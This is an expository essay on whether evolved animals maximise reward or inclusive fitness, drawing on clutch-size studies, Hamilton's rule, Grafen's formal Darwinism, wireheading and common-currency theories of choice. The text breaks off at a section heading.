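# Do evolved animals maximise reward or offspring?

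## What "reward", "offspring" and "maximise" mean

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits spread because the organisms that carry them leave more descendants than their rivals. Over many generations it has produced bodies and behaviours that look designed for reproduction. Animals with complex brains also learn within a single lifetime, repeating what brought them food or warmth and avoiding what hurt them. Neuroscientists explain this learning by reward, a signal inside the animal that strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. Biologists and economists often describe an animal as maximising something, and these two processes suggest it could be offspring or reward.

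In an imaginary experiment, a mother rat has time either to fetch her pups, which lie scattered outside the nest, or to press a lever for a dose of cocaine. *Psychostimulants and social behaviors* lists retrieving pups, along with nursing them and keeping them warm, among the kinds of care that directly affect their chances of survival. Real experiments have included parts of this setup. Mother rats will repeatedly press a lever that delivers pups, according to *What can challenging reproductive contexts tell us about the rat's maternal behavior?*. In *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli*, Pereira and Morrell (2020) had new mothers choose between a compartment they associated with their litter and one they associated with cocaine.

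On one description, this rat maximises offspring. She fetches her pups because that is how rats come to have descendants, and if she presses the lever for cocaine instead, the drug has interfered with a mechanism that normally works. On the other description, she maximises reward. Pups and cocaine are then two sources of the same thing, she goes to whichever yields more, and nothing has malfunctioned if she chooses the lever. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because the two descriptions predict the same behaviour in a cage without a lever, and partly because "reward", "offspring" and "maximise" each have several meanings.

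### Offspring and fitness

"Offspring" is shorthand for fitness, a measure of how well an organism or a heritable trait does at leaving descendants, compared with its rivals. A rat that raises eight pups while her neighbours raise twelve is therefore less fit than they are. According to *Different proxies, different stories?*, most modern definitions agree that fitness should reflect the expected representation of an individual's genes in the population at some future time. Biologists have not agreed on one mathematical definition for every kind of population, as *What is the best fitness measure in wild populations?* notes.

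The word "expected" keeps luck out of the measure. Suppose a hawk takes one of two genetically identical rats before she breeds, while the other raises ten pups. Their counts differ by ten, but selection has no heritable difference to act on. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, therefore follows the biologist Alan Grafen in defining the fitness of a design of animal as the average number of offspring that animals of that design produce. Symons also shows that a raw count can make a useful defence look like a defect. If fever helps mammals to fight infection, the animals with the highest fevers may still leave fewer offspring than animals with no fever, because the healthy ones never caught anything.

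Some births add more to a parent's fitness than others, because a pup that dies before breeding passes on none of its mother's genes. *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing* measures fitness by grandchildren in a human population where, on average, only 65% of a parent's children lived to fifteen. By this measure, a parent of many frail children does not score higher than a parent of a few healthy ones. Some biologists object to it because it credits parents with qualities that belong to their children.

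Young, Chesterton and colleagues (2023), in *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*, compared several ways of counting descendants. They used genealogies from two Swiss parishes to estimate each person's expected share of the local gene pool about ten generations later. Of 3,475 people born between 1575 and 1735, 73% had made no genetic contribution to the parishes' 1990 population. The number of grandchildren predicted a person's share best, and the number of births explained 30% less of the variation. The number of children who reached adulthood predicted it no better than the number of births, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The result may not apply to other populations, because the study covered only two farming communities and did not count descendants who moved away.

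In spotted hyenas, too, counting grandoffspring works better than counting offspring, and the reason is easier to see. *The legacy of privilege* (Mosna, Courtiol and colleagues, 2026) uses 29 years of records from clans in the Ngorongoro Crater in Tanzania. Cubs there inherit their mother's social rank, which daughters usually keep for life, and higher rank brings earlier access to food and dens. About a fifth of the females produced half of all the offspring, but only 8% produced half of the grandoffspring. In both sexes, the number of grandoffspring tracked long-term genetic contribution more closely than the number of offspring did. Some of that advantage is built in, because counting a generation later leaves one less generation in which chance can change the outcome. Even so, a cub born to a top-ranking mother can be expected to leave more later descendants than one born to a bottom-ranking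 mother.

A formal way to handle this is to weight each offspring by its reproductive value, roughly the contribution that an individual of its kind can expect to make to the distant future. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* builds its definition on this quantity. In simplified notation:

F = (R − E) / E

Here R is the parent's share of its offspring's reproductive values, and E is the parent's own expected reproductive value. A rat with E = 2 and R = 3 has a fitness of 0.5, and a rat whose R equals its E has a fitness of zero.

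Relatives complicate the count further. A gene in the mother rat is likely to be in her sister too, so it can spread through what the mother does for her sister's young. Inclusive fitness is fitness that also counts an organism's effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition in the 1960s under which selection favours helping a relative:

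rb > c

In Hamilton's rule, c is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full sisters. Suppose the rat loses one pup of her own by helping her sister, who then raises three more. Then rb = 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds c = 1, so a tendency to help in this way will spread. Following one of the helper's rare genes confirms this. Her own pup would have carried it with probability 1/2. Each of her sister's pups carries it with probability 1/4, so the three extra pups carry 0.75 copies on average, against 0.5 lost. *Evolutionary stability and the rarity of grandmothering* applies the same weights down the generations, 1/2 for a child and 1/4 for a grandchild. On those weights, an ageing female who gives up one more infant to help her children breed must gain more than two extra grandchildren by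 doing so.

An animal that maximised fitness would therefore not always have as many young as possible, or save every one. *Values in evolutionary biology* quotes the philosopher Alex Rosenberg and the biologist Daniel McShea, who observe that the fittest organisms are sometimes those that have fewer offspring in a harsh season and more in a lush one. A rat who leaves her pups may still be maximising fitness, but if she leaves them for cocaine she probably isn't, since the drug does nothing for her relatives or for any later litter.

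### Reward

"Reward" covers four things that can come apart.

The reward function is the inherited rule that determines how much reward each event produces. In a new mother rat, contact with pups produces a lot of reward, as do food and warmth. The reward signal is the momentary quantity in the brain that strengthens or weakens the behaviour that led to it. The circuits that carry such signals, chiefly the dopamine neurons of the midbrain and their targets, are loosely called the reward centre. Value is a learned prediction of future reward from a given situation. Once the rat has learned that pressing the lever delivers a drug, the sight of the lever has a high value, even before any drug has reached her. Pleasure is a feeling, distinct from all of these. A signal could in principle strengthen a habit without the animal enjoying anything, and an observer can measure lever presses far more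 easily than a rat's enjoyment.

Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine from the gaps between neurons, which prolongs dopamine's action without any of the events, such as contact with a pup, that normally trigger it. Obtaining reward by acting on the reward signal directly, instead of on the events that normally produce it, is called wireheading. If the rat presses the lever for cocaine, "she maximises reward" may be true of her signal, but it is false of the events that her reward function evolved to pick out.

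There is also the question of how much reward, and when. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a program can learn to act from reward signals rather than from examples of the right action, usually defines the value of a situation s as the expected sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones discounted:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

E stands for the expected value, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Suppose the lever gives the rat ten units at once and nothing afterwards, while the pups give three units at each of five successive moments. A rat that maximises reward should fetch the pups if γ = 0.9, which makes them worth about 12.3, but press the lever if γ = 0.5, which makes them worth about 5.8. We can therefore predict little from the claim that an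 animal maximises reward until someone specifies the discount as well as the reward function, much as we can predict little from the claim about offspring until someone specifies which descendants count.

### Three senses of "maximise"

Biologists and economists write down what looks like the same equation. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, sets the two versions side by side:

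Natural selection: max { w(Fᵢ) | Fᵢ ∈ F }

Economic agent: max { u(Aᵢ) | Aᵢ ∈ A }

In the upper line, selection picks the trait Fᵢ with the highest fitness w from the set F of traits available in a population. In the lower line, an agent picks the action Aᵢ with the highest utility u from the set A of actions open to it. Utility is the economist's measure of how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. Schulz thinks the resemblance is misleading, partly for a reason already familiar to philosophers of biology. Selection works by small improvements on what already exists, so it can get stuck on a design that is better than its near neighbours but worse than some distant alternative, whereas the economist's agent surveys all the options and takes the best. Schulz adds that the upper line implies only that the fittest trait available at a given time is selected, not that the population's average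 fitness rises.

The two lines also differ in where the maximising happens. An agent compares its own actions, but nothing inside a rat compares the traits of a population of rats. It therefore helps to keep three senses of "maximise" separate.

As-if maximisation means behaving as a maximiser of some quantity would, whether or not anything in the organism represents that quantity. Schulz's example is the red knot, a shorebird. If the knot's feeding choices match those of a bird that balances eating now against learning about other food, it is an as-if maximiser of that balance, whether or not it calculates anything.

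To pursue a represented goal, an organism must also encode that goal internally and use it to choose actions. Suppose a mother rat's brain encodes something like "all pups in the nest". If she searches for a missing pup, and finds a new route when an experimenter blocks the old one, then having all her pups in the nest is a represented goal of hers.

In the weakest sense of "maximise", to maximise a quantity is to be the product of a process that favours it. Breeders selected greyhounds for speed over many generations. A greyhound asleep on a sofa is still a product of that selection, but it would be odd to say that it is maximising speed.

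If the mother rat presses the lever while her pups grow cold, her behaviour makes her an as-if maximiser of reward, at least of immediate reward, and not of fitness. Her represented goals may be neither. Her brain may well encode the lever and the place where the pups lie, but it would be much more surprising if it encoded a count of future descendants, and it is not obvious that she represents reward either, as opposed to reward being something that happens in her. As a product, she fits both descriptions, because selection among her ancestors favoured fitness and learning in her own lifetime favoured reward. So someone who says that she maximises offspring, meaning what selection favoured, does not contradict someone who says that she maximises reward, meaning what her choices look like. This distinction resolves much of the dispute, though not all of it.

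### Proximate and ultimate explanation

Biologists usually approach such disputes by distinguishing proximate from ultimate explanations. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism that produces a behaviour now, and an ultimate one describes the selection that put the mechanism there. The Harvard zoologist Ernst Mayr (1961) illustrated the distinction by asking why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire began its migration south on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers, all of which he considered legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right cues, which the screech owl nesting next to it lacks. The days had shortened past a certain length. A cold air mass had also come through that day. Mayr called the winter famine and the genetic constitution ultimate causes, and the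 day length and the cold, acting on the bird's physiology, proximate causes. He thought many heated arguments about causes in biology arose because one side had proximate causes in mind and the other had ultimate causes in mind.

Mayr concluded that an individual animal can act purposefully, as a programmed computer can, because it runs a program encoded in its DNA, but that natural selection cannot, because it is a historical process. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* explains that, on this account, the warbler's flight can be explained without attributing any goal to the bird, including the goal of reproducing.

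The ethologist Niko Tinbergen expanded the scheme to four questions in 1963, which Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, sorts into two proximate and two evolutionary ones. For the mother rat's retrieving, the proximate questions are what mechanism produces the behaviour and how that mechanism develops in the individual. The evolutionary questions are how the behaviour came down to her through her ancestors and how variations in it affected fitness. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends giving up the word "ultimate" because biologists use it for both history and function, which are easy to confuse. Chance can be part of a trait's history but not of its function. *Ultimate explanations concern the adaptive rationale for organism design* (2013) keeps the word and ties it to function. That usage fits the rat best, since the question here is what her maternal behaviour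 is for.

For pup retrieval in an ordinary cage, reward works well as the proximate explanation of the rat's behaviour and offspring as the ultimate one. She fetches the pups because contact with them is rewarding, and it is rewarding because females who found it so left more descendants. Mayr's two kinds of cause are not competing alternatives, as Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues point out in *More on how and why*, an article otherwise critical of how biologists have used them.

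Knowing why pups are rewarding to a mother rat does not help explain what she does at the lever, because we would still not know whether she finds them more rewarding than cocaine, which played no part in the selection of her ancestors. Symons makes the general point that a claim about adaptation is a claim about the past. His example is the human taste for sugar, which is an adaptation whether or not it does anyone good today. In a mismatch, the present environment differs from the ancestral one in a way that makes an evolved mechanism work against fitness. The ultimate explanation is still true, but it does not predict what the animal does now.

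Mayr's distinction also cannot decide whether an animal works by pursuing reward, by pursuing offspring or by some other means, because that is partly a dispute about which proximate mechanism it has. A brain that pursued reward would be a proximate mechanism, but so would one that estimated its likely number of descendants and chose accordingly, or a set of reflexes with no common scale of value.

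Four views remain. The offspring view is that an organism maximises inclusive fitness, and that drugs and other novelties disturb this. The reward view is that an animal with a complex brain maximises reward, whatever the effect on its descendants. The third view is that it maximises neither and is an adaptation-executer, meaning that it runs mechanisms that raised fitness in its ancestors' environment but does not pursue fitness itself. The fourth is that the animal maximises reward, and that selection shaped its reward function to produce offspring.

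## The case that organisms maximise offspring

Behavioural ecologists study how the behaviour of wild animals contributes to survival and reproduction, and many of them use the offspring view as a working method. They treat an animal as an agent with a limited set of options, calculate which option would give it the highest fitness, and check whether real animals take it. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch quotes a textbook by Davies, Krebs and West, who write that individuals "should be designed by natural selection to maximize their fitness". This means only that animals should behave as if they were maximising fitness.

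### Predicting the size of a clutch

A bird that lays more eggs has more chicks to feed, so each chick gets less food. Suppose that a chick's chance of surviving is 1 − 0.1b, where b is the number of eggs in the clutch. The number of young that the bird can expect to raise is then

b × (1 − 0.1b)

Two eggs yield 1.6 surviving young, four yield 2.4, five yield 2.5, six yield 2.4 and eight yield 1.6. If the bird lays ten, every chick starves. The model therefore predicts a clutch of five, even if the bird could easily lay more.

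A more realistic model would include the mother's later offspring. Suppose that raising chicks wears her out, so that each egg she lays reduces the number of offspring she has later by 0.2. A clutch of five now yields a net 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 offspring and a clutch of four yields 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6, so she should lay four. But an ecologist who predicted five, found four and then assumed a reduction of 0.2 would not have explained the result. The match counts as evidence only if someone has measured the reduction separately.

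The ornithologist David Lack proposed in the 1940s that birds lay the clutch that produces the most surviving young. *Optimizing great tit clutch size in a fluctuating environment* (Boyce and Perrins, 1987) examined this idea using records of nearly 4,500 great tit clutches laid in Wytham Wood, near Oxford, between 1960 and 1982. The average clutch had about 8.5 eggs, but clutches of twelve produced the most surviving young, so on Lack's simple model most of the birds were laying too few eggs.

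One possible explanation is that the birds differ. A pair that lays twelve eggs may hold a better territory than a pair that lays eight, and the second pair might lose chicks by copying the first. Pettifor, Perrins and McCleery tested this in the same wood by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. They reported in *Individual optimization of clutch size in great tits* (1988) that parents generally did best raising about as many chicks as they had laid eggs. This supports the offspring view better than a match between the two averages would have, because the experiment compared each bird with what that same bird could have achieved.

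### Good years and bad years

Boyce and Perrins favoured another explanation, that the largest clutches did especially badly in bad years. This matters because selection does not always favour the type with the highest expected number of offspring.

Imagine two types of bird that breed true and live for one year. The safe type leaves 2 offspring every year, while the risky type leaves 1 in a bad year and 3.5 in a good one. Good and bad years are equally likely, and each year is good or bad for all the birds at once. A risky bird averages (1 + 3.5) / 2 = 2.25 offspring, more than the safe bird's 2. But over one bad year and one good year, it has 1 × 3.5 = 3.5 descendants, while a safe bird has 2 × 2 = 4. Because numbers multiply from year to year, the geometric mean predicts long-run growth, and for the risky type it is √(1 × 3.5), or about 1.87, compared with 2 for the safe type.

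After ten good years and ten bad ones, a safe founder has about 1,049,000 descendants and a risky founder about 276,000. The risky founder's expected number of descendants after twenty years is still far higher, at about 11 million, because the few histories with many good years produce enormous numbers. But the risky founder finishes ahead in only about one history in four, and that proportion shrinks towards zero over time.

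The outcome would be different if each bird had its own luck. About half of the risky birds in a large population would then do well each year, so the type would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and replace the safe type. An individual risky bird has the same prospects in both cases, so we can't tell which type selection favours from one bird's expected offspring alone. We also need to know whether other risky birds fail when it does.

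In *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, Grafen (2006) still uses the ordinary average, but of relative fitness, which here is a bird's number of offspring divided by the population's average that year. If the two types are equally common, the population averages 2.75 offspring per bird in a good year and 1.5 in a bad one. The safe type's relative fitness is therefore 0.73 in a good year and 1.33 in a bad one, which averages 1.03, while the risky type's averages 0.97. So the safe type maximises expected relative fitness.

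Some difficulty remains. When the risky type is very rare, almost every bird leaves 2 offspring, so the risky type's relative fitness is 1.75 in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one, which averages 1.125. Its share of the population is therefore expected to rise next year, even though a good year and a bad year together shrink it by an eighth relative to the safe type. Expected relative fitness predicts the average change over one generation, which is what Grafen's theory concerns, while the geometric mean predicts which type will probably prevail in the long run.

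### Grafen's link between genes and choices

We could not tell from successful predictions about great tits whether to expect the same of other animals. Grafen looked for a general justification by connecting the mathematics of gene frequencies with the mathematics economists use for rational choice.

For the genetic half he uses an equation that George Price published in 1970:

w̄Δp̄ = Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + E[wᵢΔpᵢ]

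Here wᵢ is the number of offspring of individual i, and pᵢ is the frequency in that individual of a given allele (a version of a gene). A bar marks the population's average, and Δ marks a change from one generation to the next. The covariance measures how far carriers of the allele out-reproduce the rest. The last term accounts for any bias in inheritance, and it averages zero if each of a parent's alleles is equally likely to be passed on. Suppose that two of four animals carry an allele and leave 3 offspring each, that the other two leave 1 each, and that offspring copy a single parent. The covariance is 0.5 and the average number of offspring is 2, so the allele's frequency should rise by 0.25, which matches the actual change from two in four parents to six in eight offspring.

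Among relatives, an animal's number of offspring depends partly on what others do for it. Grafen therefore rearranges the equation so that offspring, weighted by relatedness, count towards the animal whose action produced them instead of the animal that bore them. The covariance is then between the allele and inclusive fitness.

For the other half, he describes a decision-maker who picks the best available strategy across all the situations it might meet. In his example, an animal can eat or hide. Hiding is worth 0.9. Eating is worth 1.05 if a predator is far away, but if the predator is near, the animal has a 0.2 chance of dying, which reduces the value of eating to 0.84. The animal should therefore eat unless the chance that the predator is near exceeds about 71%.

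The animal can also hear whether the reeds rustle loudly. Suppose the predator is near 40% of the time, and the rustling is loud 90% of the time when the predator is near and 20% of the time when it is far. After a loud rustle, the chance that the predator is near is 75%, so the animal should hide. After a quiet one, the chance is about 8%, so the animal should eat. An animal with the best strategy behaves as though it knew these probabilities and revised them correctly on hearing the reeds, although a reflex to freeze at loud rustling would be enough to produce that behaviour.

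Grafen then proves four results that connect the two halves. If every individual uses the best strategy, no allele's frequency is expected to change, and no other available strategy would spread if it appeared. If all individuals fall short of the best strategy by the same amount, no frequency is expected to change, but a better strategy would spread. If individuals differ in inclusive fitness, the expected change in each allele's frequency equals its covariance with inclusive fitness relative to the population's average. The fourth result is the converse of the first. If no frequency is expected to change and no available alternative would spread, every individual acts so as to maximise its inclusive fitness. Grafen emphasises this result because it starts from premises only about genes and concludes that animals behave like sophisticated decision-makers.

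The proofs need several strong assumptions. Fitness effects must be additive, so that two helpers together contribute the sum of what each would contribute alone. The size of an effect must depend on the animal that acts, not on the recipient's ability to use the help. Fitness must not depend on how common each strategy is. Every individual must face the same problem when averaged over all situations.

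Grafen uses an imaginary insect to show how easily the last of these assumptions can fail. A female could give up two daughters so that her sister, who already has two, can raise two more. In many social wasps and bees a female is related to her full sister by 3/4, so she gains 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and loses 2, and helping looks like a mistake. But suppose the daughters must found a nest together, and four succeed 60% of the time while two succeed only 10% of the time. She then loses 0.1 successful nests and gains 0.75 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.375, so she should help. A third and fourth daughter add more to the chance of success than a first and second, and Grafen's general formula does not allow for that.

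Genes in the same body may also benefit from different offspring. If a male rat has three sons and five daughters, his offspring count is eight for most of his genes. It is five for genes on his X chromosome, which only his daughters inherit, three for those on his Y chromosome, and zero for those in his mitochondria, which offspring inherit from their mother. Grafen expects the organism as a whole to look designed to maximise the first count, because it applies to far more genes.

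### Whether selection reaches the optimum

Birch accepts Grafen's proofs but doubts that they justify what behavioural ecologists assume. His main example is sickle-cell anaemia. One copy of the sickle-cell allele protects a person against malaria, while two copies cause severe disease. Where malaria is common, selection keeps both versions of the gene in the population. When both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their children have no protection and another quarter have the disease. The population can remain in this state indefinitely, although many people in it do not have the fittest available combination of alleles.

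A population can also meet Grafen's conditions for an optimum without being stable. If everyone had exactly one copy of the allele, everyone would be as fit as possible and the conditions would hold, but a generation later only half would have one copy. Birch concludes that Grafen's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable population, which is where ecologists expect to find optimal behaviour.

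The biologist Peter Hammerstein has compared evolution to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before its last one. Sickle-cell anaemia would be a temporary stop, ending when a mutation arises that protects against malaria without causing disease. Birch thinks this defence may work for traits that have had a long time to evolve in a stable environment, but it does not help Grafen's proof, which assumes no mutations.

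Selection can make a whole population less fertile. Kaj Sotala retells a textbook example in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Some bushes evolve trunks, and their shade kills the bushes around them, so the tall form spreads. Once every plant is a tree, the trees shade one another, and each uses resources for its trunk that could have gone into fruit, so average fitness is lower than it was among the bushes.

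R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930 does not rule this out, although many biologists took it as proof that selection raises average fitness. On the modern reading that Birch explains, the theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that would occur if each allele's average effect on fitness stayed constant. Selection often alters those effects, as it does when the trees become common.

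The example is less damaging to the claim that individuals maximise. A tree that stayed short would die in the shade, so each tree is doing the best it can given the height of the others. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no individual could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Birch describes a proposal by Gardner and Welch to extend Grafen's framework along these lines by treating the current mix of strategies as part of the environment, so that a strategy is optimal only for that mix.

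Some mixes of types keep changing. Sotala describes bacteria that produce a toxin and its antidote. They kill off their rivals, but once only immune bacteria remain, those that stop making the toxin save energy and do better. When the toxin has disappeared, those that also stop making the antidote do better still, and then toxin producers can invade again. At each stage the spreading type has the highest fitness, but no type stays the fittest. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, goes further and finds it implausible that selection of this kind maximises any quantity closely related to fitness. Gardner and Welch's proposal can be used to identify the best strategy at a given moment, but it does not imply that the animals we observe will be using it.

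Grafen's reply to a set of commentaries, *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), admits some overselling but rejects every claim of substantive technical error. Okasha and Paternotte, in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, sympathise with his aim because they agree that Darwin's argument from selection to design needs a formal account of design. Birch instead suggests working backwards from animals that come close to maximising fitness. The special conditions that make this possible must have held among their ancestors, and biologists can look for evidence that they did. This approach seems more useful for the great tits, because the experiment with their chicks is evidence about great tits in one wood and doesn't depend on a theorem.

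### What a social animal would be maximising

Even where selection settles, theorists disagree about what the resulting animals maximise. *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) compares the strategy that selection favours with the strategy that a rational agent would choose. If the two strategies match whenever the agent has a certain utility function, the animals behave as if they had that function. *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* (Paternotte, 2020) explains Okasha and Martens's results and tries to extend them.

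Suppose two sisters, with a relatedness of 1/2, can each help the other. Helping reduces the helper's offspring by 1 and increases the recipient's by 3.

| This sister | The other sister | Own gain in offspring | Own gain plus half of the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps | helps | 2 | 3 |
| helps | does not help | −1 | 0.5 |
| does not help | helps | 3 | 2.5 |
| does not help | does not help | 0 | 0 |

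An agent who cares only about her own offspring never helps. By not helping, she gains 3 rather than 2 if her sister helps, and 0 rather than −1 if her sister doesn't. An agent who adds half of her sister's gain to her own always helps. Under Hamilton's rule, selection also favours helping, because half of the sister's gain of 3 exceeds the helper's loss of 1. Where effects are additive, animals therefore behave as if they valued their relatives' offspring in proportion to relatedness.

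This utility function can fail when the effect of an action depends on what the partner does. In Paternotte's example, two animals play a game in which they gain 2 each if both choose H, 1 each if both choose L, and nothing if they choose differently. If relatedness is 1/4 and a quarter of the population is type H, an H animal meets another H about 44% of the time, because relatives tend to be the same type. Its fitness is then 0.875, compared with 0.8125 for an L animal, so selection favours H. But an agent who adds a quarter of her partner's payoff to her own, and who expects a partner to choose H a quarter of the time, chooses L because she gets 0.9375 from L and only 0.625 from H.

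A utility function that Grafen proposed in 1979 gives the right answer. The agent's utility is 3/4 of her actual payoff plus 1/4 of the payoff she would have received if her partner had acted as she did. Her expected utilities are 0.875 for H and 0.8125 for L, which equal the fitnesses of the two types. Okasha and Martens showed that this function works for games in which mutual helping brings an extra benefit, and Paternotte showed the same for every game with two players and two actions.

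Paternotte also argues that Grafen's function fails in a game with three actions, in which animals cooperate fully, partly or not at all. At a relatedness of 1/4, full cooperators do better than both other types only when the allele for cooperation has a frequency above 1/3. For Grafen's agent, however, mutual full cooperation is always a Nash equilibrium. The two results are compatible, because a Nash equilibrium concerns what is best when the others already cooperate fully. The allele's frequency is then close to 1, well above the threshold, so selection would also keep full cooperation in place. The example leaves open whether Grafen's function works for larger games.

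Other theorists doubt that any single function covers every case. According to Paternotte, Lehmann and Rousset (2014) found that social animals could be maximising many different quantities, even where Hamilton's rule correctly gives the direction of selection. *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?* (2015), by Lehmann and the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, models populations divided into local groups. They found no simple, general goal that individuals appeared to pursue. When selection was weak, however, individuals behaved as if maximising a weighted sum of their own and others' payoffs.

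Defenders of inclusive fitness rely heavily on the assumption of weak selection. If a mutation changes behaviour only slightly, its effects on fitness are small and nearly additive, much as a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. Theorists widely agree that, in that case, animals at equilibrium act as if they were maximising inclusive fitness. This argument applies better to the gradual refinement of a trait than to a choice between two very different actions.

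Another defence uses a general version of Hamilton's rule, rB > C, which holds without additivity. Here B is a statistical measure of how well the partner's genes predict the animal's fitness, and C is the same measure for the animal's own genes. Okasha objects that B and C cannot be an individual's goal, because they depend on the rest of the population and the individual does not control them. Paternotte replies that economists already accept utility functions with similar features. In regret theory, for example, a person's satisfaction with an outcome depends on what another choice would have brought.

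Paternotte is right that rational choice theory does not forbid utility functions that include population statistics. But the more freely a theorist can add such statistics to an animal's utility function, the less it means to say that the animal maximises something. We could recognise a rat as pursuing offspring if she behaves as if she valued her sister's pups half as much as her own, but less easily if her utility function changes whenever the proportion of helpers around her changes.

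### Whether selection has fitness as its target

Sotala questions a more basic assumption of the offspring view, that evolution optimises animals for fitness at all. He argues that selection acts on particular traits, such as dark wings or thick fur, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours them.

Sotala illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths, of which 36 have two copies of an allele for pale wings, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. He breeds from all of the first group, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth contributes 100 alleles to the next generation, the pale allele leaves 45 copies for every one it started with and the dark allele leaves 32.5. The pale allele is therefore fitter, and its frequency rises from 60% to 67.5%. Yet it would be strange to say that the breeder was optimising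 his moths for fitness, when he wanted pale moths. Sotala notes that the arithmetic would be the same if birds, rather than a breeder, removed the dark moths.

The favoured trait also keeps changing in nature. Dark peppered moths spread in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. Sotala concludes that evolution was not optimising the moths for any single thing. He argues that we should expect evolved minds to pursue what selection favoured more directly, such as caring for their young, rather than fitness itself.

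A reader replying beneath the essay accepts most of these facts but disputes the comparison with the breeder, arguing that the traits nature favours "are not drawn from a hat". The breeder decides on a colour first, and his decision makes that colour fit. In the wild, the surroundings determine which colour helps a moth to survive and reproduce, and that colour spreads. When the surroundings change, the favoured colour is again the one that helps moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction are better candidates than either colour for what selection optimises.

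On this point the reply seems right. Pale moths became common again after the air cleared, which someone could have predicted by asking which moths would leave more offspring, but not by assuming that selection was simply for dark wings. The bacteria are a harder case, because selection itself causes the changes that reverse it. Even so, each reversal favours whichever type is reproducing better at the time.

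In his answer, Sotala agrees that behaviour which once raised fitness may continue after it stops doing so. But he rejects the stronger claim that people were selected for one goal, fitness, and now behave in ways completely divorced from it. He argues that evolution gave people many desires that have always competed with each other, and never made surviving offspring their only explicit goal. Some of these desires are closely connected with having children, while others, such as the desire to make art, are connected only remotely.

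The two positions are more compatible than the exchange suggests, because the reply is about selection, while Sotala's strongest point is about the minds that selection produced.

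## The case that animals with brains maximise reward

An animal often has only seconds to decide what to do next, and it can use only what its own body and brain detect. The case for the reward view starts from these limits. An animal could cope with them by comparing its options on one internal scale and learning from experience which ones bring reward. A count of offspring would be of little use for either choosing or learning.

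### A common scale for choosing

Suppose a mother rat is hungry, the nest is getting cold, and she can smell a cat near the only food. Going out would feed her, but it would chill the pups and might kill her. Her hunger and her fear act through the same legs, so they have to compete for control of them. The physiologist Charles Sherrington called the point where such competing demands converge a final common path. In 1975 the biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly used this idea to argue that an animal needs a common measure for its different motivations.

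The physiologist Cabanac (1991) complained that ecologists' theories of optimal behaviour never explain how an animal decides. He proposed that it chooses whatever gives the greatest sum of pleasure, counting displeasure as negative. In one experiment, volunteers in swimsuits walked on a treadmill in a climate chamber. They rated the temperature and the exertion separately at 25 combinations of temperature (5°C to 25°C) and slope (level to 24%). In other sessions, Cabanac fixed either the temperature or the slope and let them adjust the other. They chose a cool room for a steep slope and a lukewarm one for level walking, combinations for which the two ratings had a high sum. He found the same pattern with mixtures of sweet and sour. Salon's *The point of pleasure* (2004) describes another test, in which people played a video game while the room cooled. According to Cabanac, they stopped as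 soon as their displeasure at the cold just outweighed their pleasure in the game.

These people traded one kind of discomfort against another in a regular way, and their ratings predicted the balance they chose. But pleasure may not have caused the choices, since the same mechanism might have produced both the choices and the ratings.

Rats can't give ratings, but their choices can be just as orderly. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover let rats choose between sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain, and found that the rats valued the two together at roughly the sum of their separate values. They concluded that the brain must represent all competing goals on a single dimension. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, points out that this is a claim about the mechanism of choice, and that choices may fit a common scale even if the mechanism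 has none. For example, the giant sea slug eats almost any animal matter it meets, including the eggs of other sea slugs, but while it lays its own eggs, it releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving. It behaves as if its own eggs were worthless as food, although nothing in it represents their value.

A slug can manage with such overrides because few of its decisions require a compromise. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) argues that a fixed order of priorities works less well for an animal with many needs and many ways of meeting them. If the rat always put safety first, she would refuse a large meal to avoid the slightest chance of meeting a cat. But very hungry animals often accept dangers that well-fed ones avoid. Spurrett adds that the common scale could not be a concrete quantity such as calories, because the animal may be short of water at one moment and time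 at another.

He doesn't claim that an animal must have such a scale, and he expects real ones to be patchy. An omnivore might rank its foods finely but use a cruder rule to switch between feeding and fleeing. Still, there is some direct evidence from the brain. Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher recorded neurons in monkeys choosing where to look to earn juice. Before each eye movement, the activity of the neurons for each target varied with the juice the monkey could expect from looking there. Later work found similar activity for social rewards. In people, activity in the ventral striatum, one of the main targets of dopamine neurons, rises with money, food and social reputation. We would expect these results if the brain used a common scale, but they are correlations, so we can't tell from them how much choices depend on it.

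### How an animal could learn from reward

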